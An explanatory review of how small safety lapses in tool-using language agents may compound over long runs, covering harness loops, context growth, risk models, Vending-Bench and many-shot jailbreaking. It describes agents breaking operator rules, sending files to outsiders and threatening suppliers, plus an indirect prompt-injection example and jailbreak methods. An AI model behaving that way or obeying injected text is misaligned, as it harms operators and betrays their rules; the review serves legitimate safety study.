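# How repeated tool loops compound small safety failures in language agents

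## How a tool loop works and where a small failure can enter

A language agent is a large language model (LLM) that a program runs in a loop. On each pass, the model reads some text, requests an action such as opening a file or sending an email, and gets the outcome back as text to read before its next request. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". People use them for writing and debugging code, research and office work. Each decision depends on the results of earlier passes, so a small lapse near the start, such as a message sent to the wrong person, may still be in the text the model reads fifty actions later. The evidence so far is mixed on whether and how such lapses make later ones more likely.

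Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the order of model calls in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses each action based on what it has read so far. Choosing actions this way makes agents useful for tasks whose steps nobody can list beforehand, but it also means that one wrong action can change everything after it. The guide names "the potential for compounding errors" as a drawback of this autonomy.

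One example is an office assistant that can read files, search mail and send messages, much like the one in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026). The company that deploys it has given it one standing rule, never to email anyone outside the company. A manager asks it to work through a supplier contract, which means reading the draft, comparing it with last year's version, collecting comments from colleagues and preparing a marked-up copy. During this work, an outside lawyer asks for the draft. The assistant should decline and pass the file to someone inside the company. A constraint is a rule like the one against outside email, stated somewhere in the text the model reads. A deviation is an action that breaks a constraint, departs from the assigned goal or helps with harm.

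### One pass of the loop

A model by itself turns text into text. It cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains; the software around it supplies those abilities. Engineers call that software the harness. In the definition that *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives, the harness decides, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it stops. One pass of the loop, or step, runs in this order:

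1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will read before its next output. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, normally comes first. Descriptions of the tools, the user's request and the history so far follow.
2. The model reads the context and emits a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments: read a file, for instance, and here is the path to the contract.
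3. The harness executes the call. The model never touches the file itself.
4. The harness appends the call and its result to the history.
5. The harness sends the enlarged text back, and the model reads all of it again before choosing the next call.

The loop stops when the model answers without requesting a tool. A run is the whole sequence of steps in one task, which papers often call a "trajectory". In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) write the loop as a short algorithm and report that most popular agents share it, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The order of the context varies a little. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, company policies and saved memory records come between the user's objective and the conversation history, and the newest observation comes last.

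Most of what follows depends on the fifth item. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) makes explicit that model calls are independent of one another, so the context has to carry the entire state and history of the task. In Codex, a working product described in Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the prompt after each tool call begins with the old prompt, unchanged, because the server can reuse its earlier computation only if the beginning of the text is identical. Codex therefore generally adds a new message rather than altering an old one, even when a user changes the permissions halfway through. As a result, mistakes also stay in the context word for word. If something enters the context at step 3 of a 100-step run, the model reads it again on each of the remaining 97 steps, unless the harness removes it.

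The assistant's actions also have effects that persist outside the history. An email stays sent and an altered file stays altered, so an earlier step can affect a later one even if the harness has cleared the history.

### What the context holds after 1, 10 and 100 steps

The figures in this table are illustrative. They are based on a system prompt of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 1,500 tokens for the tool descriptions and the manager's request, and 1,750 new tokens per step, of which 250 are the model's output and 1,500 are the tool's result.

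| Steps completed | System prompt | Tools and request | Model's own output | Tool results | Total tokens | System prompt's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 1,500 | 250 | 1,500 | 3,750 | 13.3% |
| 10 | 500 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 15,000 | 19,500 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 500 | 1,500 | 25,000 | 150,000 | 177,000 | 0.3% |

The growth rate is realistic for coding work. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. When a step followed a tool result and added to the context, it added an average of 1,746 tokens in Claude Code and 1,783 in Codex. Most sessions are much shorter than a hundred steps. The median session had 15 steps of this kind, though one in ten had 135 or more. But the long sessions contribute most of the steps, so a typical model call comes many steps into a long session. The median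 call came with about 119,000 tokens of earlier text, and a 500-token system prompt would make up 0.4% of that.

Tool results are shorter in some other settings. *TurnCost* (2026) reports medians of only 118 to 286 tokens per tool result and 60 to 134 turns per run across four pairings of a model with a coding harness. Part of the gap comes from comparing medians with averages, since a few very large results pull an average up. The largest results in *TurnCost* ranged from about 13,000 to 33,000 tokens, and a long contract would be a similarly large result. At 500 new tokens per step, the system prompt in the table would make up about 1% of the context after 100 steps. Real system prompts can also be much longer than 500 tokens; the one for Codex is several hundred lines long.

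By either set of numbers, the operator wrote very little of what the model reads late in a run. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined real runs of recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that tool results take up the largest part of the context and keep growing. For the office assistant, these results are contract clauses, old mail and colleagues' comments.

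The shares in the last column do not measure influence. In one of Chen's tests, the model GLM-5.1 had a company rule somewhere in a context of 5,900 tokens. Rules in that study were about 47 tokens long, less than 1% of the text, and GLM-5.1 never broke them. Real runs usually have longer contexts, so the test shows only that a small share does not by itself make a rule ineffective.

### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

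*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes properties that discussions of "long" runs often confuse. A long task needs many steps, a long context contains many tokens, and long-term memory keeps information from one step or session available at a later one. Information that remains available after the session ends matters most here.

Any of these can occur without the others. The office assistant might take 100 steps on the contract and still have a short context if the harness keeps replacing older text with a brief summary (a procedure called compaction). Or it might open one enormous contract and have 150,000 tokens in its context at the second step. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. For Claude Fable 5 it is 1,000,000 tokens, according to Tirmazi and colleagues, and a run growing at the table's rate would need about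 570 steps to fill it. Anthropic also describes agents with memory, which write notes to a file outside the context and read them later. A Claude model playing Pokémon used its own notes to resume multi-hour training sequences after its context had been reset. If the office assistant saves a note that outside counsel may receive drafts, it will read that note next week in a new context, with the company's rule near the top and hardly any other history.

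Suppose a researcher pads a context with 100,000 tokens of irrelevant text and the model starts to ignore its instructions. This is evidence about the effect of long contexts. The model made no decisions of its own during the padding, so the experiment doesn't test whether making a hundred decisions causes an agent to behave worse.

### Rules from training and rules from the context

Developers train some safety behaviour into an agent's model, so that it refuses certain things wherever they come up. A model that has learned not to disclose a customer's social security number, for example, needs no reminder. The office assistant's rule is different. Sending a contract to an outside lawyer is normal, helpful work, and no general training could teach a model that this particular company forbids it, so the rule exists for the model only as a sentence in the context.

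To measure how much depends on the sentence stating the rule, Chen gave seven models nine tasks, each with a rule and a later request that would break it. Five of the rules were company policies, such as a ban on outside email or a spending limit. The other four were trained norms, which models often follow unprompted, such as not deleting a production database. With the rule in view, no model broke it in 189 episodes. With no rule stated, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time. For company policies this is hardly misbehaviour, because nobody had told the models not to. When the harness condensed the earlier text, violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies but only 6 for trained norms.

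*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, turns this into a general argument. The harm in harmful text is in the words themselves, but whether an action is harmful depends on what authority someone has granted, which the model's output does not show. The paper concludes that training cannot make actions safe and that a check outside the model is needed. Chen's results support the premise but do not require that conclusion, since a visible rule held every time.

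Training is also less reliable for actions than for chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared the two on 2,304 prompts and found that some models refused unsafe requests in chat but carried them out through tool calls. In the worst cases, models carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

A constraint's position in the context also matters. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking that puts hard safety boundaries above user requests and gives each instruction a level of authority. Codex labels its messages by authority, with system messages at the top, followed by developer, user and assistant messages. If the ban on outside email is in the system prompt, it appears at the start of every model call with high authority. If the assistant read the ban in a policy document it opened at step 2, the ban is in one tool result among many.

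### Four places where a failure can enter

A small failure can most obviously enter through the assistant's own actions. Suppose that at step 12 it emails the receptionist at the outside law firm to ask when the lawyer is free. The email contains no contract text, but the rule still covers it. From step 13 onwards, the context contains that email, followed by a tool result confirming delivery. A model that treats its own past behaviour as a pattern to continue now has an example of breaking the rule without consequences.

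Retrieved text can introduce a failure even when the assistant has made no mistake and nobody intends harm. While searching for comments on last year's contract, the assistant finds a thread in which colleagues routinely sent drafts to outside counsel. The thread makes the forbidden action look like normal practice, even though it contains no instructions, and it stays in the context for the rest of the run.

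An attacker can get in the same way. The supplier's draft might contain a line in white type instructing any AI system that reads the file to send the marked-up copy to the supplier. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the way harnesses combine material from every source into one stream of text, so the model cannot reliably tell a privileged instruction from text in a document. Tools make this confusion more dangerous because an agent can act on it, for example by sending a file, while a chatbot would only write something wrong.

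The rule itself can also lose influence as more text accumulates between it and the decision it should govern, or the harness can delete it by leaving it out of a summary. Both failures can happen without anyone adding anything harmful to the context.

In a real run, these would be hard to separate. A rule lost from a summary allows the first outside email, that email becomes the precedent for the next, and a saved note carries the habit into another session. Xu and colleagues expect this sort of growth in general, because each small deviation changes the state from which the next decision starts and so makes further errors more likely. This is plausible, but the loop also gives an agent chances to recover. Anthropic stresses that agents get "ground truth" from their surroundings at every step, in the form of tool results. A bounced message, or a colleague's reply asking why the draft went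 to a law firm, would reach the office assistant through the same channel as the supplier's hidden line and might stop it.

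## Three patterns of risk over a long run, and how to tell them apart

In a level shift, the agent's risk is higher from the first step and stays higher by the same amount for the rest of the run. The office assistant, for example, might be more likely than a chatbot to break the ban on outside email simply because it has a tool for sending email. In accumulation, the risk is equal at every step, but a run of 200 steps is more likely than a run of 20 to contain a deviation somewhere. Compounding is a stronger claim, that an earlier deviation makes later ones more likely or more serious. In the assistant's case, its minor email to the law firm's receptionist would have to raise the chance that it later sends the contract.

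Papers often use "compound" more loosely. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that a small per-step error rate "compounds across dependent steps", but a fixed error rate produces only accumulation as defined here. An operator should respond differently to each pattern. If deviations compound, catching the first one early is especially valuable. If they merely accumulate, the operator has to make each step safer or the run shorter. A level shift calls for work on the model or its instructions before the run begins.

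### Level shifts: what happens when a model gets tools

The clearest evidence of level shifts comes from giving models the same harmful request with and without tools. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, used 1,040 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one harmful intent, stated directly in one prompt and expressed through tool calls in the other. The tool version lowered refusal rates from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Requests involving fraud or discrimination got through more than half the time. Hate speech mostly did not, probably because the harm lies in the words themselves and is hard to break up into innocent-looking operations.

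Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, added the parts of an agent's setting one at a time to see which affected refusals. They gave eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the harmful requests from AgentHarm, a safety benchmark for agents. Adding an agent system prompt without tools changed little. Refusals fell when the tools were visible, even if the instructions still asked for an answer in prose, and fell further when the instructions asked for a tool call. The total drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, which went from refusing 94% of the requests to refusing 10%. Showing the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop, or 23% to 62% after the researchers removed the system prompt's instruction to emit tool calls.

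When tools were present, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but that signal had to be stronger before the models refused. Rodríguez and colleagues measured it just before the first token of the response, so a build-up over many steps cannot explain the difference. They switched off the models' thinking modes where they could, so the drop in refusals may be a different size in models that reason before acting.

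In a smaller experiment, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested whether two open-weight models would follow rules given in their context. The models handled transfers at a simulated bank, which capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. With tools, Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was worded, and Mistral 7B in 0% to 76%. The abstract reports perfect compliance without tools, but in the paper's results Mistral gave rule-breaking advice without tools in up to 18% of cases. In one example, a model without tools refused to move $2,000. With tools, it proposed two transfers of $1,000 and then made both. Because it proposed both before making either, the second transfer isn't evidence of one lapse leading to another, though it could look that way in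 a log.

Safety reminders in the system prompt can reduce level shifts. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, they lowered the share of requests refused in chat that still led to unsafe tool calls from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B and from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B.

### Accumulation: the same risk at every step

Suppose each step has a probability e of being a deviation, whatever happened before. The chance that one step is clean is 1 − e, and the chance that n steps in a row are clean is (1 − e)^n. The chance of at least one deviation is therefore

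1 − (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.5% and n = 200, the chance of a clean run is 0.995^200, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one deviation. The expected number of deviations is 200 × 0.005 = 1.

The same reasoning gives the longest run that meets a chosen standard of reliability. If p is the chance that a step goes right and s is the required chance that the whole run does, then p^H = s, and taking logarithms gives

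H = ln(s)/ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show how small gains per step allow much longer runs. At 99.5% per step, an agent has an even chance of a clean run up to about 138 steps. Raising p to 99.9% extends this to about 693. Stricter standards allow far fewer steps. With p at 99.5%, an operator who wants a 90% chance of a clean run can allow 21 steps, and one who wants a 99% chance can allow only two.

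The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of being correct and that the model never corrects itself, so any error fails the task. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration. In their experiments, accuracy fell during a run, partly because models err more when their own earlier errors are in the context. For safety, it is sometimes realistic to assume that errors can't be corrected, because the assistant can apologise for an outside email but the run still contains it.

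A level shift and accumulation together can look like compounding. If tools raise the risk per step from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one deviation in 200 steps rises from 18% to 63%. The difference in a single step would be 0.4 percentage points, which few experiments could detect. A study that compares short chats with long agent runs could therefore find a large gap even if no deviation had influenced another.

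### Compounding: what changes after the first deviation

The table compares constant risk with risk that rises from 0.5% to 5% per step after the first deviation and stays there.

| | Constant 0.5% risk | 5% risk after the first deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of at least one deviation in 200 steps | 63% | 63% |
| Expected deviations in 20 steps | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Expected deviations in 200 steps | 1.0 | 4.3 |
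| Deviations per run that has any, 200 steps | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Average risk at step 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Average risk at step 200 | 0.5% | 3.3% |

The top row is the same in both columns because the two models are identical until the first deviation. The expected number of deviations is 4.3 because a 200-step run spends an average of 73 steps in the riskier condition. Each of those steps has a 5% chance of a deviation, which adds about 3.7 to the average of 0.63 first deviations per run. A benchmark that records only whether a run failed would give both agents the same score. With 20-step runs, a benchmark would need a great many runs to distinguish an average of 0.10 deviations from 0.14.

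Counting deviations is better but can also mislead. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do workspace tasks, found evidence of unsafe behaviour at two or more stages in 97.7% of 4,461 unsafe runs. It also found 818 unsafe runs with no such evidence at the stage where the agent delivers its result, so a reviewer who read only the finished work could have missed them. But evidence at several stages doesn't establish compounding, because one bad decision can leave traces in the plan, in the tool call that carries it out and in the final report.

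Differences between tasks can also look like compounding. Suppose half of the assistant's tasks involve no outsiders and carry no risk, while the other half carry a constant 1% risk per step. The average risk at the first step is 0.5%. In any run that has had a deviation, the risk is 1%, twice that average, because deviations occur only in the risky tasks; the deviation itself didn't raise the risk. The same mixture can make risk appear to fall over time. By step 200, most of the risky runs have had a deviation, so the average risk among the runs that are still clean is down to about 0.12%, although the risk never changed within any run.

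An experimenter can get around this by intervening. For example, they could copy the office assistant's run after step 12, when it has just emailed the receptionist, and edit the copy so that it declined to send that email. They would then continue both versions many times and count later deviations. Unlike error rates in finished logs, this comparison can show that the email caused any difference, because the task, the length of the context and the remaining work are practically the same in both versions.

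*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) varied the history more coarsely, by running agents through the same stream of emails with and without memory of earlier interactions. It plotted the running total of unsafe responses, and the agent without memory had the lowest total throughout. If memory only raised risk by a constant amount, the gap between the totals would widen at a steady rate, whereas compounding would make it widen faster and faster. The paper presents the comparison as descriptive and does not claim that it shows risk growing over time.

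### Recovery decides how much compounding costs

An agent whose risk stays at 5% after one deviation never gets back to normal. Real agents sometimes do, for instance when a bounced message prompts the assistant to reread its rules. The simplest way to include this is a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability a, and an agent that is off track recovers with probability r. In the long run the share of bad steps, b, settles where departures balance returns:

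(1 − b) × a = b × r, so b = a/(a + r).

If an agent has a 0.5% chance of going wrong at each step, and a 50% chance of recovering at each step after that, about 1% of its steps are bad in the long run. If the chance of recovery is only 2%, the share is 20%, because the agent stays wrong for an average of 50 steps instead of two. The 20% share takes time to build up, reaching about 8% after 20 steps and 18% after 100.

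Both agents meet the definition of compounding. Even for the agent that recovers quickly, a step has a 50% chance of being bad if the previous step was bad, compared with 0.5% if it was good. Evidence that one deviation makes another more likely is therefore little help in predicting the eventual damage unless we also know the recovery rate.

Some models rule out recovery. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) fitted a chain of five risk levels, from safe to violated, to 285 runs in which Claude Sonnet carried out simulated workplace tasks, and kept another 72 runs for testing. In their model, an agent that reaches the violated level can never leave it. This is sensible for data leaks, since a sent email can't be taken back, but it means their claim that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety follows from how they built the model. Their five-step forecasts are more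 informative. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration and debugging the chance was below 5% from any level. The 85% may be too high, because the labels were based mostly on which tools and files an agent had used and didn't capture whether it had removed private data from an email before sending it.

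With all the tasks pooled, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46% from the mild level but only 30% from the critical level, two levels higher. Mild states were especially common in the research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. When Dhodapkar and Pishori looked at each type of task separately, the expected order returned.

### The worst case: cost that grows with the square of the run

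Imitation learning trains a program to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the upper limit on the penalty from compounding mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the result for a task of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into, its expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

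A first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of roughly ε each time, and it can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about εT². With ε = 0.5% and 20 steps, this limit is 2, compared with an expected total of 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. At 200 steps the limit is 200, so the learner could lose every step. Doubling the length of a run doubles the expected number of spoiled steps under accumulation but quadruples this limit.

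The limit depends on which situations the error rate is measured in. A program that learns to drive from recordings of good driving never sees a car halfway off the road. Its low error rate applies only to situations like those in the recordings, so how it will behave elsewhere is unknown. Ross and colleagues also prove another limit, uTε, for a learner whose error rate is measured in situations its own actions create. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. Their training method, DAgger, therefore lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation that arose, and trains the learner on the answers.

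This does not work for every problem. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if the learner can query the expert as it goes. The paper's intuitive explanation is that the learner cannot get back on track after a mistake.

The bound applies to language agents only by analogy, and it describes a worst case, so it doesn't predict how any given agent will behave. Models learn much of what they do by imitating text, but developers also use reinforcement learning to train them on the models' own attempts, which include situations that follow a mistake. How well this teaches them to recover from a safety deviation, as opposed to a failed test or a wrong file path, has to be measured.

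### Is the risk constant in practice?

Most of the evidence on these patterns concerns whether agents finish tasks, not whether they stay safe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute of that human working time. If so, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the 50% length, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% lengths that are a sixth to a quarter of the 50% lengths, which is shorter than a constant risk predicts.

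In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted curves that let the risk change over time, and for every model the best fit had a risk that falls as the task goes on. Compounding should make the risk rise, so this result would be reassuring.

But a curve of success against task length cannot show this. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same kind of curve, as the mixture of safe and risky email tasks did above. Zhao instead compares two separate runs of a task with one run of a similar task twice as long. If risk is constant within a task, succeeding in both short runs is exactly as hard as succeeding in the long one, because the total number of risky minutes is the same. If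 risk rises during a task, the long run is harder.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's records, no model showed a clearly falling risk. The results suggested a rising risk for all five of the strongest models in METR's earlier data release. Results from the newer release were less consistent, and when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. Even a real rise might not be compounding, because the test treats a one-hour task as if it were the first hour of a longer one, and long tasks may be harder per minute. Zhao recommends running agents on the same task cut off at several lengths, with repeated runs and deliberately inserted errors.

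*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks of varying length. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This drop is weaker evidence of compounding than it seems, because one of the tasks is to keep a ledger, where a single wrong balance can make every later balance wrong even if the model makes no new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by judging each update against the model's previous answer, whether or not that answer was right. Mittal's projections are also inconsistent. A reliability of 0.61 per step gives a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but the paper projects 42%.

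### Vending-Bench: runs that hold together or collapse

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a simple but very long job. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

If small errors were independent and equally likely throughout, runs by one model should resemble one another. At an error rate of 1%, a run of 2,000 messages would contain about 20 errors, usually give or take four or five. The actual runs varied far more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, more than twice the $844 of the one human who tried the task, but it sold nothing in one run. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded in one run and failed within a few days in four others.

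The collapses often began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the delivery date, an agent assumed that its order had already arrived, tried to stock the machine and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to report it to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and emailed new threats every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. In these runs, the deviations became more serious as well as more frequent.

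Part of the spread may come from the business itself, since a machine without stock earns nothing and an agent without money can't restock. But Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped running the business with about half of its starting money left, so lack of cash does not explain every collapse.

A full context does not explain them well either. The agents saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, and Backlund and Petersson compared the day this window filled to the day sales stopped. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167. Nine averages are too few to rule out a link, and context length may still matter in other ways. For example, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window, whereas Mittal found that shortening the context made success fall faster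 as tasks got longer.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rate of collapse is weak evidence about current agents. According to *AutoVend* (2026), the benchmark's successor covers a full simulated year and includes a version in which several agents compete. Even in the original benchmark, collapse was not always permanent. At message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, and it then stopped doing anything useful. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on an old delivery email, worked out that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock the machine, and started selling again.

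## The agent's own past behaviour as examples to follow

When Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened its supplier in *Vending-Bench*, the threat became part of the text it read before writing its next threat, which was harsher. Language models are good at continuing patterns in text, so a simple explanation for runs like this is that the agent imitated its own earlier messages.

In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context without any change to its parameters, would make this possible. If a prompt gives several English words, each with its French translation, and then one more English word, the model will translate that word too, even without being told to. This helps the office assistant mark up the fourth clause of a contract in the same house style as the first three. But the examples in a context can also show unwanted behaviour.

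### Many-shot jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes one that uses in-context learning. The prompt is a long fictitious conversation in which an assistant complies with every harmful request from a user, followed by the request the attacker wants answered. Each pair of request and answer is called a shot. The answers came from another model that had no harmlessness training, not from the target model.

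On Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, five shots had no effect and 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 shots were enough for all five models tested, including GPT-4. These models are now several generations old, so the exact counts matter less than the regularity behind them. With n shots, the results followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C × n^(−α) + K.

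The left-hand side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful answer, which falls as that answer becomes more likely. C sets where the curve starts, α sets how quickly it falls as shots are added, and K is the level it approaches with unlimited shots. Log-probabilities are useful here because they show a harmful answer becoming more likely long before the model gives one.

The next table uses made-up values to show what the formula implies. It assumes a one-word answer, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

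| Shots | Probability of the harmful answer, C = 6 | Probability of the harmful answer, C = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 16 | 22% | 5% |
| 64 | 47% | 22% |
| 256 | 69% | 47% |

Doubling C makes a harmful answer extremely unlikely after one shot. But an attacker can undo the change by using four times as many shots, because the number of shots required is proportional to C^(1/α).

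Safety training had much the same effect. Anil and colleagues measured the curve during ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations and during reinforcement learning, and both raised C while leaving α about the same. They also trained models on harmless responses to attacks of up to ten shots. This made harmful answers less likely at the start, but additional shots still raised their probability about as quickly as before. A short context may leave an attacker too little room for the attack to work, but a longer context removes that protection.

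The same type of curve appeared on harmless tasks such as trivia questions, which suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to bad examples. If so, it could be hard to prevent without damaging the model's ability to learn from useful examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer.

### Why more training only delayed the attack

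Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation. Suppose a model has learned several kinds of behaviour and uses its context to infer which one it should produce. It starts with some prior odds that the text comes from a harmful assistant rather than a harmless one, and every example shifts those odds. Leaving out a term for how efficiently the model learns from each example, their law implies

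odds after n examples = prior odds × r^n,

where r is how many times likelier an example is to come from the harmful assistant than from the harmless one. If the prior odds are one to a million and r is 2, it takes 20 examples to make the harmful assistant the better guess. Training that cuts the prior odds to one to a billion raises this to only 30. The training has changed where the model starts but has left r alone, so the model still knows what a harmful assistant would write and still recognises one from examples.

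When Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the tuned version had lower prior odds for harmful behaviour, yet enough examples brought the behaviour back. This fits the account well, but other formulas fitted real models about equally well, and Arora and colleagues do not claim that language models are Bayesian learners. The formulas also give different predictions for how much training helps. With the made-up numbers above, the trained model needs ten more examples under the Bayesian law, but four times as many under the power law.

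### Later work on training and on filler text

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result from fine-tuning in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some many-shot attacks that ended with a proper refusal. This flattened the curve, in some cases completely. In one test with 48 examples of an assistant insulting its users, two AI judges rated only 3% or 4% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with at least 97% of the trained model's. The trained model learned a harmless number pattern from examples as well as the original did.

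Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better because half of the training attacks used disguised user and assistant labels, which helped the model generalize to new attacks. Its context window was only 8,192 tokens, so they couldn't test it against hundreds of shots. Still, their result suggests that the unchanged exponent reported in 2024 is a property of particular training methods, not of language models in general.

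A second defence strips the official role labels out of user input so that a fake conversation looks less like a real one. In tests, this helped against outside attackers, but it offers little protection from an agent's own log, because the office assistant's earlier tool calls really are the assistant's messages and the harness is right to label them that way.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, questioned whether the examples matter. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful answers, harmless answers or meaningless text, and asked Llama and Qwen models for something harmful. The length of the context predicted whether the attack succeeded better than the number of examples did. In the Llama models, harmless question-and-answer pairs worked at least as well as harmful ones.

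Most of these tests included an instruction that already pushed the model towards misbehaving. Under a safe instruction, the models largely resisted, though harmful answers rose somewhat near the maximum length. So Kim and colleagues may have measured how long contexts weaken a model's resistance to a bad instruction, and harmful examples could still have an effect of their own. But if context length weakens safety more generally, a long log could do so without containing a single deviation. Any experiment on bad examples in an agent's log therefore needs a comparison log of the same length with nothing bad in it.

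### Does a tool loop write its own shots?

A tool loop produces a transcript that looks very similar to a many-shot prompt. Each step adds a situation (a tool result) and the assistant's response to it (a tool call). The office assistant's email to the law firm's receptionist would be one such shot.

The numbers are very different, though. At a 0.5% risk per step, a 200-step run contains one deviation on average, and five shots had no effect even on Claude 2.0. The content is milder too. A note asking when a lawyer is free says much less about the character of its author than instructions for making a weapon. Anil and colleagues also found that examples from one narrow category, discrimination, failed to produce deceptive answers, while a diverse set that left out deception succeeded. If agents behave similarly, a few emails to outsiders might encourage more emails to outsiders but would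 be unlikely to lead to, say, falsified records. (Kim and colleagues found no such advantage for diverse examples, so this is uncertain.)

Most steps in a run are also benign, but the Bayesian account suggests that only some of them do much to offset the bad one. An assistant that ignored the email rule would read contracts and search old mail just as a careful one would, so for those steps r is close to 1 and they barely change the odds. A step in which the assistant could have emailed an outsider but declined to is much stronger evidence of a careful assistant. By this reasoning, the effect of the benign steps depends mainly on how often the assistant kept the rule when it could have broken it, and a long run may contain very few such opportunities. This extends the theory further than Arora and colleagues tested it, since their law assumes that all the examples show the same behaviour.

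Finally, the record is the agent's own, which may give it more influence over what the agent does next. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that text in the assistant's role is usually text the model produced itself while following its rules. A model might therefore have learned to trust such text as a guide to how it should act. But a real deviation is usually something the model was already inclined to do in that situation, so if it does the same thing again, that inclination may have caused both lapses, and the first may have had no effect on the second.

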